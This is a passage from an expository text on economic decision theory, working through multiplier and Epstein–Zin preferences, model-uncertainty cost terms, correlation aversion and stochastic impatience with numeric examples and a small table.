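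For multiplier preferences, I is θ times relative entropy, which is the average under ℓ of the logarithm of the ratio of ℓ's probability to the model's. Suppose the model gives even odds of a future worth 8 or 2, and θ = 4. In the worst case, the probability of getting 8 falls to 18 percent. Expected utility is then 3.09 and I is 0.87. Before rounding, they add up to 3.97, the certainty equivalent from the ordinary formula.

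For Epstein–Zin preferences with an EIS above 1 and a negative α, the cost is

I(ℓ‖m) = E_ℓ(V next) × [exp(((1 − q)/q) × D_q(ℓ‖m)) − 1],

where q = α/(α − ρ) and D_q is the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. This cost is proportional to expected utility. In the limiting case φ = log, the worst case gives the 8 a probability of 20 percent. Expected utility is 3.2 and the cost is 0.8, for a total of 4.

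The table shows the worst-case probability of the better outcome when the model gives even odds.

| Future utility | φ = log | Multiplier, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 18 or 12 | 40% | 18% |
| 16 or 4 | 20% | 5% |

Under the logarithm, an extra 10 units of sure utility makes the person much less pessimistic, so they like to face a risk together with other consumption, which is why they prefer early news. Under multiplier preferences, sure utility does not change their pessimism, so they do not care about timing at β = 1. But full persistence doubles both outcomes, which makes the person far more pessimistic.

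Theorem 2 assumes a stronger form of IRRA, in which R never falls and its slope never decreases. The hyperbolic φ with a positive b violates this assumption because its R levels off at 1 − γ. The robust form still applies to it, because the proof only requires the certainty equivalent to be concave in utilities. This holds whenever 1/A is concave, and for the hyperbolic φ, 1/A is linear and therefore concave.

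The same is true of φ(x) = log(x − 0.9), for which 1/A is x − 0.9. Someone with this φ also acts as if guarding against a wrong model, yet can prefer full persistence to independent risks. Fear of a wrong model therefore does not imply correlation aversion, even though the standard correlation-averse preferences can all be interpreted as reflecting that fear.

If doubt is the right interpretation, it could help explain why people seem less risk averse in a laboratory than in financial markets. An experimenter tells subjects the odds, but nobody knows the true process for consumption growth. The theorem cannot establish that doubt is the right interpretation, because the two formulas describe identical choices.

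### A limit from impatience

Stochastic impatience, which Patrick DeJarnette and colleagues introduced in 2020, further constrains φ. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prizes a person gets, and there are two payment dates, one for each prize. Under stochastic impatience, the person prefers to assign the earlier date to the larger prize.

Paying the larger prize sooner and the smaller one later gives the higher expected discounted utility, but it also makes the good outcome better and the bad outcome worse. Let the prizes be worth 2 and 1 units of utility, let β = 0.9 for the delay, and suppose the person has no other consumption. Paying the larger prize sooner then gives 2 or 0.9, and paying it later gives 1.8 or 1. With φ = log, the two arrangements are equally good, because 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 × 1. At R = 2, paying the larger prize sooner is worth 1.24 and paying it later is worth 1.29,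 so the person prefers to hedge by taking the smaller prize sooner and the larger one later.

Other consumption makes the condition easier to satisfy, so the limit matters most when the prizes are large compared with everything else the person has. Stanca reports a general finding by DeJarnette and colleagues, and later by David Dillenberger, Daniel Gottlieb and Pietro Ortoleva, that both Epstein–Zin and multiplier preferences satisfy stochastic impatience only if risk aversion is not too high relative to 1/EIS.

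In the Epstein–Zin model, the gap between risk aversion and 1/EIS also creates the motive to hedge. Correlation aversion and stochastic impatience are compatible only if that gap is modest. In the example with no other consumption, R can be at most 1, so at an EIS of 1.5, risk aversion over wealth can also be at most 1. The long-run risk model uses a risk aversion of 7.5 to 10.
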